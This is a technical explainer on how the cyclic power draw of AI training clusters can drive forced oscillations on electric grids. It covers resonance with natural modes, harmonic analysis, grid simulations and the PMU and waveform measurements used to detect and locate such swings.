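# Detecting forced oscillations on power grids and tracing them to AI computing loads

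## What a forced oscillation is and why computing loads can cause one

A forced oscillation is a sustained swing in the voltage, frequency or power flow of an electric grid, caused by a device or load that pulses at a regular rate. It lasts as long as the pulsing does. The usual causes have been faulty valves and controls at power plants. Large AI data centers are another possible cause, because thousands of their chips raise and lower their power draw together.

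When the power on a transmission line rises and falls every two and a half seconds, a frequency of 0.4 hertz (Hz), the grid operator has to find out what is driving it. Peak Reliability faced this problem on September 5, 2015, when it coordinated most of the western North American grid. Its software reported that a natural north–south swing of the grid had almost stopped dying away, a warning of possible instability, but nothing about the lines, generators or demand that day explained the change. According to *Interconnection Oscillation Analysis* (2019), a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent, the cause was a small generator in the Nevada area pulsing at 0.395 Hz. It moved the flow on a nearby line by only about 6 megawatts (MW) from peak to peak, but the swing spread across the whole western grid because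 the grid has a natural frequency close by, at 0.403 Hz. The software could not distinguish the generator's pulsing from the grid's natural swing.

### Natural modes and damping

All the conventional generators on one alternating-current grid turn in step. The power that flows between two of them depends on the angle between their rotors. A rotor that pulls ahead sends out more power and slows down, while one that falls behind sends out less and speeds up, much like two heavy wheels joined by a spring. When a line trips or a plant fails, the rotors overshoot and swing back and forth around their common speed, and the power flow on the lines between them swings too.

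Each pattern of swinging is a natural mode with its own frequency. In theory, a grid of *n* generators has *n* − 1 modes, according to *Modes of Inter-Area Power Oscillations in the Western Interconnection* (2021) from WECC, the body responsible for grid reliability in the West. Most modes involve a few neighboring machines. A handful are inter-area modes, in which the generators of one region swing against those of another, usually at 0.1 to 1 Hz. In the most widespread western mode, at 0.35 to 0.45 Hz, generators in Alberta swing against those in British Columbia and the northern United States, which in turn swing against those in the south. A mode centered on Colorado has the same frequency range. A western operator who sees a 0.4 Hz swing therefore has two natural explanations to rule out before suspecting a particular machine or load.

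The damping ratio measures how quickly a mode dies away. One divided by the ratio gives roughly the number of cycles before the swing is gone, so a mode with 5% damping takes about 20. WECC regards 10% or more as safe, less than 5% as low and less than 3% as very low. It puts the widespread north–south mode at 5 to 10%. The averages NERC calculated from recorded disturbances are a little higher, between 9 and 16% for the main modes of the eastern, Texas and western grids.

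These frequencies change with the state of the grid. They rise when less spinning mass is online, which is why WECC finds them near the top of their ranges when demand is light. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems of AI sites, instead describes them falling from 0.5–0.8 Hz toward 0.1–0.3 Hz as wind, solar and other inverter-based plants replace conventional generators. Lower inertia alone does not easily explain that fall, so recent measurements are a better guide than a table of modes.

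### Telling a forced oscillation from a natural one

A forced oscillation is a swing in the grid driven by a pulsing device. The device sets the frequency, which can be anything, and the swing does not fade while the pulsing continues. A natural oscillation is the grid's response to a disturbance, which occurs at the grid's own frequencies and fades unless damping has failed. Software that fits a decaying wave to a forced oscillation returns a damping ratio near zero. NERC's *Forced Oscillation Monitoring & Mitigation* (2017) warns that this does not mean the grid is unstable, and the Nevada case shows how easily the ratio can be misread.

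NERC's *Recommended Oscillation Analysis for Monitoring and Mitigation Reference Document* (2021) describes several other clues for operators. A pulsing machine seldom produces a pure sine wave, so a forced oscillation at 0.25 Hz often comes with harmonics, which are smaller swings at multiples of that frequency, such as 0.75 and 1.25 Hz. Inter-area modes have no harmonics, so finding them is good evidence of forcing. Their absence proves little, since some forced oscillations have no harmonics or have ones too faint to detect. Forced oscillations also tend to appear on quiet days, whereas natural ones usually lose their damping when the grid is under heavy stress. The best clue is a measurement that distinguishes a steady swing from a separate, well-damped mode at nearly the same frequency. The steady swing is then most likely forced.

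Operators need to distinguish forced oscillations from natural ones because the remedies differ. For a forced oscillation, the advice in slides published by NASPI (2017), an industry forum on grid measurement, is to disable the input. For a natural one, operators have to change how they run the system, for example by cutting the power they send over long lines. They have little time to act when the system really loses damping. On August 10, 1996, after line outages and the loss of all 13 units at the McNary hydroelectric plant, a natural oscillation in the western grid grew to about 1,000 MW, voltage collapsed and the grid broke into four islands.

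Such events are rare, but small forced oscillations occur "almost every day," according to Slava Maslennikov of ISO New England, which runs the grid in six northeastern states (*ISO-NE has developed a groundbreaking software solution to locate the source*). In *Power System Oscillations*, Trudnowski (2025) considers detecting a sustained oscillation a solved problem, but thinks determining whether it is forced or natural still needs research.

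### Resonance

Most forced oscillations stay near their source. They spread when the driving frequency lies close to a natural mode, since each push then arrives in time with the grid's own swing. This is resonance, and the simplest model of it treats two regions as two masses on one spring. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, use that model for computing loads. Let *r* be the driving frequency divided by the mode's frequency, and ζ the damping ratio written as a fraction. Compared with the shift that the same push would cause if it were steady, the angle between the two regions swings by a factor of

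$$A = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-r^2)^2 + (2\zeta r)^2}}$$

When the frequencies match, *r* is 1 and the factor reduces to 1/(2ζ). This is the resonance rule.

| Damping ratio | Cycles for a free swing to die away | Time at 0.4 Hz | Amplification at resonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 33 | 83 seconds | 16.7 |
| 5% | 20 | 50 seconds | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 25 seconds | 5 |

The load's frequency has to be close to the mode's for the amplification to be large. At 5% damping, a load that pulses exactly at the mode's frequency is amplified ten times, but one that pulses 10% below it is amplified less than five times, and one at half the frequency about 1.3 times. The Nevada generator was only 2% off, so it lost almost none of the amplification. The swing also needs time to build. For a mode at 0.6 Hz, Chaudhary and colleagues calculate that it comes close to full size after 8 to 27 seconds, depending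 on damping, which is much shorter than a training run.

Real grids follow the rule only loosely. In a simulation with 2% damping, presented in slides from NASPI (2016), the largest amplification was about 14, whereas the rule gives 25. As the simulated source moved among eleven points on the grid, the swing on the line between the regions ranged from 194 to 477 MW and was largest when the source was at the far ends of the mode. NERC lists three conditions for strong resonance: a matching frequency, poor damping, and a source near generators that participate heavily in the mode.

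Swings measured in the field have been both larger and smaller than the rule predicts. In November 2005 a steam valve failed at a power plant in Alberta and made its output swing by 20 MW at about 0.27 Hz. NERC recounts that lines between Oregon and California, 1,100 miles away, swung by 200 MW, although the mode was well damped at the time. That is ten times the swing at the plant, whereas the rule gives a factor of five at most if "well damped" meant damping of 10% or more. In 2016 a valve fault at the Grand Gulf nuclear plant in Mississippi forced a 200 MW swing, also close to a natural mode, but a line between New York and New England, 1,400 miles away, swung by only 40 MW. The rule therefore gives only a rough estimate of size. Away from resonance the largest swing usually marks the source, but at resonance, as Trudnowski explains, the oscillation takes on the shape of the mode, so the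 largest swings may be far from the source, even in another country, as in the Alberta case.

### Who watches the grid

Operators follow these swings with phasor measurement units (PMUs), devices that report the size and phase of voltage and current, usually 30 or 60 times a second, and stamp each report with satellite time. Before ISO New England installed PMUs in 2013, it had one reading every two seconds. A 0.4 Hz swing completes a cycle in 2.5 seconds, so readings two seconds apart would make it look like a ten-second swing. The shared clock also lets engineers compare distant places at the same instant, which nobody could do over a wide area during the 1996 blackout, according to NASPI (2026). The western grid now has more than 500 PMUs. PMUs measure slow swings well, but their filters can hide fast ones, according to Jenkins (2026) in *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers*.

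Several kinds of organization look at the resulting synchrophasor data. Utilities operate the lines and have the most detailed view of their own territory. Reliability coordinators monitor the grid across utility borders and organize the response when a swing spreads. ISO New England has run an automatic service since September 2017 that estimates the source of an oscillation and emails the result to control-center contacts. WECC catalogs the western grid's oscillation modes and their behavior. NERC writes and enforces standards, studies large events and issues alerts to the companies it oversees.

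### Why training draws power in cycles

Training a large AI model divides one job among thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. In each training iteration, every GPU first processes its share of the data at nearly full power. The GPUs then exchange the corrections to be made to the model, and their power falls toward idle while they wait for data from one another. None can start the next iteration until the exchange is complete, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls together. Chaudhary and colleagues give a range of one to ten seconds for an iteration, or 0.1 to 1 Hz, which is the band of the inter-area modes. An iteration of 2.5 seconds would produce the operator's 0.4 Hz. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026) write in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* that the swing can reach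 tens of megawatts at a large site. They expect smaller swings from inference, the everyday use of a finished model, because fewer machines work in step. Because the power draw resembles a square wave, it also has harmonics at multiples of the iteration frequency, so a 7.5-second cycle also pushes the grid at 0.4 Hz, three times its own frequency.

Pulsing loads are an old problem. Krajacic and colleagues give the examples of nuclear accelerators, smelters and arc furnaces, which melt scrap steel with an electric arc. They cite a 1966 analysis of cyclic loads and a 1971 study of an accelerator's effect on a large grid. Like training clusters, these loads pulse as part of their normal work. An operator can ask a plant to repair a faulty valve, but a pulsing cluster has no fault to repair, and Krajacic and colleagues rule out simply disconnecting the site.

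The risk extends beyond simulations. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports significant oscillations from computational loads that develop within seconds. Ko and Zhu (2026) note in *Grid-Aware Assessment of Forced Oscillations from Spatially Distributed Large Loads* that field measurements also show sustained oscillations at data centers.

### From a swing on a line to a training run

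To use such a swing as evidence of AI training, an analyst must show separately that an oscillation exists, that it comes from a particular site, and that the site is training a model. PMU measurements can usually show whether a sustained oscillation exists, provided it is slow enough and stands out from the grid's ordinary noise. Finding its source is harder, because a swing at a data center's point of interconnection, where the site joins the utility's network, may have come from a generator hundreds of miles away. A large amplitude there is weak evidence that the site is the source if the frequency is close to one of the grid's natural modes.

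Pinpointing the source of an oscillation does not establish what the computers there are doing. A faulty control at the site could pulse at a steady rate, and engineers who study power swings already imitate AI training with test programs that produce the same square wave without training a model. The utility may be able to find out more directly. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, an alert of May 4, 2026, asks but does not require grid planners to collect information on what each facility is for, such as AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining.

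## How large a signal a training cluster sends into the grid

Chip specifications alone give a first estimate of how much a cluster's power demand swings. Chaudhary and colleagues calculate this for the H100, an NVIDIA training chip that draws 700 watts at its rated limit and about 100 when idle. They assume that 90% of the power entering the site reaches the chips, so each chip that goes from full load to idle cuts the site's demand by 667 watts. With 100,000 H100s switching together, demand would swing between about 11 and 78 MW, a change of 67 MW, in every training iteration. Real swings are smaller because the chips seldom fall all the way to idle and do not all switch at exactly the same moment.

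### The power cycle of an iteration

An iteration starts with a computing phase. In the forward pass, each GPU runs its share of the training data through the model. In the backward pass, it works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Both passes are mostly large matrix multiplications, which keep the GPUs near their rated power. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, cite measurements in which this phase takes 55 to 80% of the cycle.

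Next, the GPUs communicate through an operation called AllReduce, which adds up the corrections from every GPU and sends the total back to each of them. The chips do little arithmetic in the meantime, so their power drops. Faster GPUs stay at low power until the slowest one catches up. How long the low-power phase lasts depends on the model. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, dense models, which use all their parameters on every piece of data, spend well over half of each iteration computing. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of data to a few specialized parts of the network, can spend more than half of each iteration communicating.

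The cluster also writes checkpoints, saved copies of the model from which training can resume after a failure. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes synchronization and checkpoint writes that take a facility from nearly full power toward an idle floor of 20 to 25% within seconds, and back just as fast. Because checkpoints come much less often than iterations, they cause occasional deep dips in power rather than a steady oscillation.

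Power can also fluctuate faster during this slow cycle. Krajacic and colleagues mention fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz during the high-power phase, and the review gives 20 to 40 Hz for jobs that communicate every 25 to 50 milliseconds. Slides from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) list two separate ranges for data center oscillations, 0.1 to 1 Hz and 5 to 59 Hz.

Each frequency range affects a different part of the grid. *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* (Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues, 2026) associates frequencies below about 1 Hz with inter-area modes and those from 1 to 2.5 Hz with local modes, in which neighboring generators swing against one another. Oscillations at 5 Hz and above can make the shafts of turbine generators twist at their own natural frequencies and wear out.

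### Reported frequencies and depths

The published figures for the slow cycle agree fairly well on frequency but not on how far the power falls.

| Source | Frequency of the slow cycle | Power in the low phase |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 0.1–1 Hz | chip at idle, about 14% of its limit |
| Krajacic and colleagues | 0.05–1 Hz | 50% of rated load in a sample trace, 10% in the deepest reported case |
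| Ko and Zhu, training | 0.5–1.5 Hz | about 70% of the high phase |
| Ko and Zhu, fine-tuning | 0.3–0.7 Hz | about 20% of the high phase |

Fine-tuning, the last row, adapts a trained AI model to a particular task. In Ko and Zhu's model, power falls further during fine-tuning than during training, but fine-tuning uses far fewer chips.

The best evidence on frequency comes from working clusters. Chaudhary and colleagues cite measurements of large jobs on H100 machines from *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025). The power swings repeated at intervals from one second to a few tens of seconds, with most of their energy between 0.2 and 3 Hz, and reached tens of megawatts per data center. Shamseldein and colleagues report that larger clusters and more intense workloads can push the swings above 100 MW.

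The depths differ partly because some describe a chip and others a whole site. A chip's power can fall by 86% while the site's falls by much less, because cooling and other equipment keep running. Krajacic and colleagues put the servers' share of a data center's electricity at 60 to 90%. If the servers take 80% of a 200 MW site and their power falls by half, the site's demand drops by 80 MW, or 40%. An analyst who knows only a site's total capacity can therefore estimate its swing to within a factor of two or three at best.

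### The load as a square wave

Krajacic and colleagues represent the load as a square wave that alternates between a high and a low level. Such a wave is the sum of a sine wave at the iteration frequency, called the fundamental, and its harmonics. Their amplitudes are

$$A_h = \frac{4P_f}{h\pi}\,|\sin(h\pi D)|$$

*h* is the harmonic number, with *h* = 1 for the fundamental, and *A_h* is the harmonic's amplitude in megawatts. *P_f* is half the difference between the high and low load levels, and *D* is the duty cycle, the fraction of each iteration that the load spends at the high level.

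For example, a cluster that draws 200 MW while computing and 100 MW while communicating changes its power by 100 MW, so *P_f* is 50 MW. If the two phases are equally long, the fundamental has an amplitude of about 64 MW and the third harmonic about 21 MW. The table gives the first five components for a 2.5-second iteration, along with those of a job that computes 80% of the time.

| Harmonic | Frequency | Amplitude, *D* = 50% | Amplitude, *D* = 80% |
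|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fundamental) | 0.4 Hz | 64 MW | 37 MW |
| 2 | 0.8 Hz | 0 | 30 MW |
| 3 | 1.2 Hz | 21 MW | 20 MW |
| 4 | 1.6 Hz | 0 | 9 MW |
| 5 | 2.0 Hz | 13 MW | 0 |

Engineers measure these amplitudes from the middle of the wave, so the 64 MW fundamental swings by 127 MW from peak to peak, which is more than the load itself swings. Adding the harmonics flattens the peaks and produces a square wave.

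The relative strength of the harmonics depends heavily on the duty cycle. At 50%, the even harmonics vanish and the fundamental is as large as it can be. At 80%, the fundamental is two fifths smaller, and the second harmonic is almost as strong. A large second harmonic therefore fits a job that computes for most of the cycle, while odd harmonics alone fit one that computes for half of it. The grid distorts these ratios over distance, so they are most useful when measured close to the site.

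A real load takes time to change power, so its waveform is never perfectly square. In a paper on several large loads at once, Ko and Zhu also use a trapezoid with sloping sides, and assume that power changes at 400 MW per second. The example cluster then needs a quarter of a second to go from one level to the other. In the even-split case, the slope reduces the fundamental by 2%, the third harmonic by 14% and the fifth by 36%. Smoothing equipment that slows the ramps will therefore remove the harmonics well before it hides the fundamental.

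Timing also varies. In their 2025 model, Ko and Zhu let the rate of each iteration vary at random with a standard deviation of 10%. If these errors are independent, the cycle drifts by about a third of its length over ten iterations, which is roughly how long a mode with 5% damping takes to build up. Variation of that size would weaken a resonance but not prevent it. The true variation may well be smaller, because Ko and Zhu derive the 10% from differences in how heavily jobs use their GPUs, not from timed iterations, and Chaudhary and colleagues describe iteration times as stable over a whole run. Steadier timing makes the peak in a frequency spectrum narrower and taller, and therefore easier to find.

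### From the load to a measurement

An instrument on the grid records the load's swing after the grid has amplified or weakened it. As long as the swing is small enough for effects to stay proportional to causes, a transfer function *G* describes this step. It gives the size and timing of the change in a measured quantity, such as a generator's speed or the voltage at a substation, for each megawatt of swing at the load. Krajacic and colleagues write it as a sum over the grid's modes:

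$$G(s) = \sum_i \frac{R_i}{s-\lambda_i}, \qquad z_h = |G(jh\omega_f)|\,A_h$$

The variable *s* is the frequency at which the load drives the grid, and *j* is the imaginary unit. The load's own frequency, *ω_f*, is 2π times the iteration frequency, in radians per second. The amplitude of harmonic *h* in the measured quantity is *z_h*. Each mode has a complex number λ_i = σ_i + jω_i, where σ_i represents its damping and ω_i its frequency. When *hω_f* matches *ω_i*, the denominator shrinks to the damping term alone and the response peaks, so each harmonic can resonate separately.

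*R_i* is the product of how strongly a load at a given site excites the mode and how strongly the mode moves the measured quantity, so it depends on location. A cluster that pulses at exactly a mode's frequency may hardly excite the mode if the cluster's site participates little in it. A PMU at such a site may likewise fail to detect a mode that is oscillating strongly elsewhere.

Krajacic and colleagues checked the formula against simulations on three test grids. One is a textbook system with four generators in two similar areas joined by a weak link. They put a data center that made up 10% of demand at the load bus (a network node) where it had more effect. With this setup, the critical mode had a frequency of 0.6244 Hz and a damping ratio of 4.16%.

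They then set *P_f* to 50 MW, as in the example above, and slowed the load down. When the load pulsed at 0.2008 Hz, an iteration of five seconds, its third harmonic fell at 0.6024 Hz, the frequency at which this grid responded most to a load of that size. At 0.1205 Hz, an iteration of 8.3 seconds, the fifth harmonic fell there too. Both loads set off large voltage oscillations, but smaller ones than a load pulsing directly at 0.6024 Hz, since the formula gives pushes of 21 and 13 MW for the two harmonics and 64 MW for the direct pulse. A strong swing at 0.6 Hz could therefore come from an iteration of 1.7, 5 or 8.3 seconds, and an analyst would have to look for a weaker spectral line at a lower frequency to know which.

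Even without resonance, the largest peak may not be at the iteration frequency. Chaudhary and colleagues simulated their 100,000-chip cluster on the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard model of the New England grid, with a mode at 0.6 Hz and 3% damping. With an iteration of 2.5 seconds and a duty cycle of 80%, the fundamental at 0.4 Hz moved the grid's frequency by 5.4 thousandths of a hertz (mHz), and the second harmonic at 0.8 Hz moved it by 6.2 mHz. Mistaking the higher peak for the iteration frequency would give an iteration of 1.25 seconds, half the true value. When the iteration was shortened to 1.67 seconds, so that the fundamental matched the mode's frequency, the grid's frequency moved by 75 mHz and the power between the two areas swung with an amplitude of 266 MW, compared with 29 MW before.

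The transfer function assumes that the grid's response is proportional to the load's swing, but this fails for large swings. In the two-area grid, the frequency of greatest response fell as the swing grew, from 0.6211 Hz at a *P_f* of 25 MW to 0.5714 Hz at 75 MW. At 75 MW, a slight change in the load's frequency also made the oscillation jump to a much larger size. A mode's frequency measured when oscillations are small is therefore only a rough guide to the frequency at which a very large cluster would cause resonance.

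In simulations of a four-bus grid with a 150 MW data center, the simple formula predicted voltage amplitudes to within about 2% at a *P_f* of 40 MW, whatever the strength of the grid. At 80 MW, its prediction was about 3% too low on a moderately weak grid, where a generator's controls had reached their limit. On the weakest grid, the voltage stayed within bounds at 70 MW but collapsed at 80 MW, even though the local mode had nearly 25% damping, which operators would consider very safe. Krajacic and colleagues chose that grid for its weakness, and a load that swings by 160 MW around an average of 150 MW is an extreme case. But the collapse shows that good damping alone does not rule out trouble from a steady pulse.

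### Where the cluster sits

To study the effect of location, Krajacic and colleagues used a long, narrow grid of five areas and 14 generators. They calculated the transfer function from each possible site to each generator at the frequency of the most critical mode. The sites with the largest effect were three buses in the area at one end of the grid. A data center at any of them changed the speeds of three nearby generators most, and also disturbed the voltage at a bus in another area. The largest *P_f* the grid could tolerate at these buses ranged from 62 MW to 217 MW, in each case a little under a third of the power flowing at the connection.

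*Evaluating the Risk to Bulk Power System Reliability from Large Load Induced Oscillations* (Biswas and colleagues, PNNL, 2026) uses simulation to find the sites and frequencies at which a pulsing load does the most harm. It places data centers at a preselected set of buses, varies the pulsing frequency and compares the amplitudes of the resulting oscillations. Krajacic and colleagues object that this method becomes slow on a large grid, and that a transfer function can rank the sites without simulating each one. However, simulation can include effects that proportional formulas leave out, such as the shift in resonant frequency.

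Ko and Zhu simulated seven large loads on a 14-generator model of the Australian grid. When the loads fluctuated by equal amounts, the grid's frequency moved by 0.034 to 0.050 Hz, depending on how they measured the risk. Shifting the fluctuation toward less sensitive sites reduced this to about 0.02 Hz. The best sites also depended on the measure of risk, so a planner could not name one place as safe.

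The same number of megawatts produces very different swings from different sites, so an analyst can infer little about a cluster's size from a remote measurement without knowing where the swing starts and how that point couples to the grid.

### Several clusters at once

When two clusters pulse at the same frequency, their effects add like waves. For two identical loads in step, Krajacic and colleagues give the combined amplitude at a measuring point as

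$$z_h = A_h\sqrt{|G_1|^2+|G_2|^2+2|G_1||G_2|\cos\Delta\phi_h}$$

where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the transfer functions from the two sites and Δφ_h is the difference in phase between them at harmonic *h*. If one cluster runs late by a time Δt, its delay shifts that difference by *hω_f*Δt.

A test of the formula on the five-area grid used two small loads, each with a *P_f* of 5 MW. When both were in the same area and in step, the voltage swing roughly doubled. When the second started half a cycle late, the swing fell to about 3% of what one load caused alone. For sites in different areas, the grid adds a phase difference even when the clusters start together. The swing from a second load in one area was 152 degrees out of phase with the first load's and partly canceled it, while the swing from a load in another area was 57 degrees out of phase and added to it. These results hold for a single measuring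 point, and loads that cancel at one bus can reinforce each other at another.

Cancellation also depends on the duty cycle. A half-cycle delay between two clusters reverses the odd harmonics but shifts the even ones by a whole number of cycles, so the even harmonics add. The signals from two clusters that compute 80% of the time could nearly cancel at the iteration frequency of 0.4 Hz and double at 0.8 Hz. A search limited to the expected iteration frequency would miss them.

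Separate training runs also do not normally pulse at the same frequency. If one pulses at 0.40 Hz and another at 0.41 Hz, they drift in and out of step every 100 seconds, and their combined swing grows and fades. In a short recording, the growth could be mistaken for a mode losing its damping, and the fading for a natural oscillation dying away. A longer recording can separate the two frequencies.

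Ko and Zhu calculated how far each load could swing before the grid's frequency moved by more than 0.02 Hz. On the 39-bus system with four loads, the limit on *P_f* was 22 MW per load if all four pulsed at the worst frequency with their effects aligned, and 68 MW if their frequencies and timing were random. On the Australian model with seven loads, the limits were 14 and 60 MW. The example cluster, at 50 MW, would exceed the aligned limit on both grids but not the random one.

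The exact limits are somewhat uncertain because they depend heavily on which frequencies a study includes and how it simplifies the generators. Ko and Zhu varied the loads' basic frequency only between 0.01 and 0.2 Hz, and their simplified 39-bus model was most sensitive near 0.04 Hz. Chaudhary and colleagues put the critical mode of the same 39-bus system at 0.6 Hz.

The mix of jobs inside a single data center has a similar effect. In their 2025 simulations, Ko and Zhu started with one large training run taking 90% of the AI load, then cut its share to 60% and filled the rest with smaller jobs. The peak near 1 Hz shrank while the components near 0.5 and 1.8 Hz grew, and at the lower shares the 1.8 Hz component was larger than the one at 1 Hz. Dividing a site's chips among many jobs therefore spreads its signal over several frequencies, making it less distinct than the signal from one dominant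 run.

### Simulations of large grids

Ko and Zhu (2025) used the largest test grids of these studies, a 179-bus model of the western grid with 60.8 gigawatts (GW) of demand and a 140-bus model of part of the eastern grid with 27.7 GW. They added seven 1 GW data centers to the western model and three to the eastern one, about 11% of demand in each. A fifth of each data center's capacity fluctuated, at a basic frequency between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz.

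In the western model, generator frequencies swung by up to about 0.2 Hz from peak to peak. The swing exceeded 0.4 Hz when Ko and Zhu halved the generators' inertia, the tendency of their spinning mass to resist changes in speed. Three large data centers caused bigger oscillations than seven smaller ones with the same total demand. Spreading the sites across the grid unexpectedly made the oscillations bigger too, because some sites were then close to additional modes. In the eastern model, the largest swing was about 0.1 Hz.

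The sizes of the simulated swings are hard to apply to a real grid because both models contain unstable modes, in which a swing grows without any outside disturbance. The western model has unstable modes at 0.852, 1.06 and 1.44 Hz. No operator could run a grid in that condition for long. For comparison, Shamseldein and colleagues describe an event on July 10, 2024, in which about 1,500 MW of load, much of it data centers, dropped off the Eastern Interconnection within moments and the frequency rose by 0.047 Hz. That grid is far larger than either model, but the difference between this rise and the simulated swings is large enough to suggest that the instability accounts for much of the swings' size.

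Ko and Zhu's analysis partly supports this reading. They compared the data centers' demand with the grid's frequency using coherence, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely two signals match at a given frequency. Coherence exceeded 0.6 around 1 Hz, where the loads pulsed most strongly, and was low at slower frequencies, where the unstable modes amplified even weak disturbances. So the simulated 1 Hz swing did come from the data centers, though its size is doubtful.

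The comparisons between cases are more useful than the sizes of the swings. When Ko and Zhu replaced seven conventional generators with renewable plants, the grid had the lowest inertia of any case but swung less than the original, because the replacement had removed the unstable mode near 1 Hz that the pulsing could excite. They also found that pulsing in a narrow band, 0.95 to 1.05 Hz, caused larger swings than the original range when the sites were close together. Both results are consistent with the resonance that Krajacic et al. and Chaudhary et al. found on smaller, stable grids.

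All these results, including those of Krajacic and colleagues and Biswas and colleagues, come from simulations. They show that a load of plausible size and rhythm can drive a visible swing if the grid has a suitable mode, and what makes the swing larger or smaller. Measurements are needed to determine how often a working cluster encounters such a mode.

### Amplified near a mode, dispersed in a strong network

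The same training cluster can cause a power swing that spreads across half a continent or one that fades within a few substations. When the cluster's load oscillates near the frequency of one of the grid's natural modes, the swing grows from one training iteration to the next until damping removes as much energy per cycle as the load supplies.

Away from a mode nothing accumulates. The load's swing simply divides among the generators that supply it, and in a strong, meshed network many of them share it over many lines. Slides from EPRI (2026), an electric power research institute, give a quick estimate of the share that reaches a nearby generator:

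$$\text{gain} = 1-\frac{S_i}{S_{tot}}$$

*S_tot* is the short-circuit capacity at the load's bus. It measures the power that would flow into a fault there and is commonly used to gauge a grid's strength. The slide does not define *S_i*, but the formula makes sense if it is the capacity that remains with generator *i* switched off. Under that reading, a generator that supplies 500 of 5,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA) takes up a tenth of the swing. On a weak part of the grid, a generator that supplies 1,000 of 2,000 MVA takes up half.

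When the example cluster's power changes by 100 MW, the change at the generator is therefore 10 MW on the strong network and 50 MW on the weak one. Each line carries only part of that change, along with its own ordinary fluctuations. Voltage also moves less on a strong network. In the four-bus simulations, Krajacic and colleagues raised the short-circuit capacity from 1,000 to 10,000 MVA, and all the voltage harmonics they tracked shrank steadily. Dominion Energy has measured this kind of signal dispersal around a data center in Virginia.

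EPRI's formula ignores the build-up of energy in a mode, so it suits only a load that pulses at frequencies well away from any mode. Whether a cluster meets this condition can change over its life, even if its chips and site stay the same. Developers set the iteration time partly through the batch size, the amount of data that the model processes before each update. Changing the batch size can move a harmonic of the load onto a mode or off it.

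## Choosing measurements that can show the oscillation

An instrument can show an oscillation only if it takes several readings per cycle and is placed where the oscillation can be distinguished from other variations on the grid. Most utilities already own equipment that can record the slow swings from AI training, at 0.1 to 1 Hz. Recording swings of 5 Hz and above requires faster instruments, which are less common and produce far more data.

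### From meters to waveforms

About 85% of commercial electricity meters in the United States are smart meters that record consumption every 15 minutes or every hour (Parshall, 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*). Their readings can reveal a site that draws the same power day and night, but they cannot show an oscillation, because a 15-minute reading averages over 360 training iterations of 2.5 seconds each.

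Control rooms rely on telemetry that updates every one to five seconds, as Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, a PNNL report. An instrument needs more than two readings per cycle to show a frequency correctly, so even one-second telemetry can't correctly show oscillations above 0.5 Hz.

A PMU samples the waveforms thousands of times per second but sends out only 30, 60 or 120 frames per second. Each frame is an estimate of the 60 Hz wave over a short time window. At 30 frames per second, each cycle of a 0.4 Hz oscillation spans 75 frames.

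Point-on-wave instruments record the waveform itself. The most common kind, the digital fault recorder, saves waveforms only when an event such as a short circuit triggers it, so it can miss a data center oscillation that continues for hours below the trigger level. Missing recordings also hamper later investigations. *Analysis of November 21, 2021, Kaua`i Island Power System 18-20 Hz Oscillations* (2023) used waveforms sampled 15,000 times a second to look for the oscillation's source, but the fault recorder had not captured one unit's waveforms.

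Continuous recording avoids this problem but produces a lot of data. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a pilot in which Dominion Energy streamed waveforms from 66 substations at 960 samples per second, producing 3.9 terabytes a day. Each day's data took several hours to transfer over one-gigabit-per-second links. Newer systems analyze the waveforms at the substation and send only the frequency, size and duration of any oscillation to the control center.

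| Instrument | Readings | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart meter | every 15 to 60 minutes | energy use | all the oscillations of a training run |
| Control-room telemetry | every 1 to 5 seconds | power and voltage | the frequency of most training cycles |
| PMU | 30, 60 or 120 per second | size and angle of voltage and current | the true size, and sometimes frequency, of fast swings |
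| Digital fault recorder | about 1,000 per second or more, when triggered | waveforms | oscillations too small to trigger it |
| Continuous point-on-wave recorder | hundreds to tens of thousands per second | waveforms | little below 60 Hz, but few sites have one |

### Aliasing

A phasor measurement unit (PMU) can report a fast oscillation at the wrong frequency. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, encountered this in 2024. Its telemetry showed swings of about 40 MW at a large load whenever consumption rose above 300 MW, but could not show their frequency (Meier, 2025, *Large Loads and Their Impact on the Grid*).

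The load was a crypto-mining data center. In October, a PMU at its point of interconnection, reporting 30 frames per second, showed an oscillation of about 7.5 Hz and 25 MW peak to peak. A fault recorder at the same location, taking 1,200 samples per second, showed that the oscillation was actually about 23 Hz and 50 MW. Chatterjee's slides, which have the same title as the PNNL report, give the size in the PMU data as 15 to 20 MW.

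The false frequency is an alias. Data with *F_s* frames per second can represent frequencies only up to *F_s*/2, which is 15 Hz for this PMU. A faster oscillation that gets past the PMU's filters appears instead at

$$f_{alias} = |f_{true} - nF_s|$$

where *n* is the whole number that brings the result below *F_s*/2. For a 23 Hz oscillation and 30 frames per second, *n* is 1 and the alias is 30 − 23 = 7 Hz, close to what the PMU reported. An analyst who has only the PMU data does not know *n*, so a reading of 7.5 Hz could come from an oscillation at 7.5, 22.5, 37.5 or 52.5 Hz. Data at 60 frames per second would narrow the choice, since they show both 7.5 and 22.5 Hz correctly.

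Aliasing could also make a fast oscillation look like the slow cycle of a training run. At 30 frames per second, a load that pulses at 29.6 Hz would appear at 0.4 Hz. The PMU's filters should remove most of such a swing, but in Texas about half of the 23 Hz swing got through. It is worth checking faster data from the same place before attributing a 0.4 Hz line in 30-frame-per-second data to training iterations.

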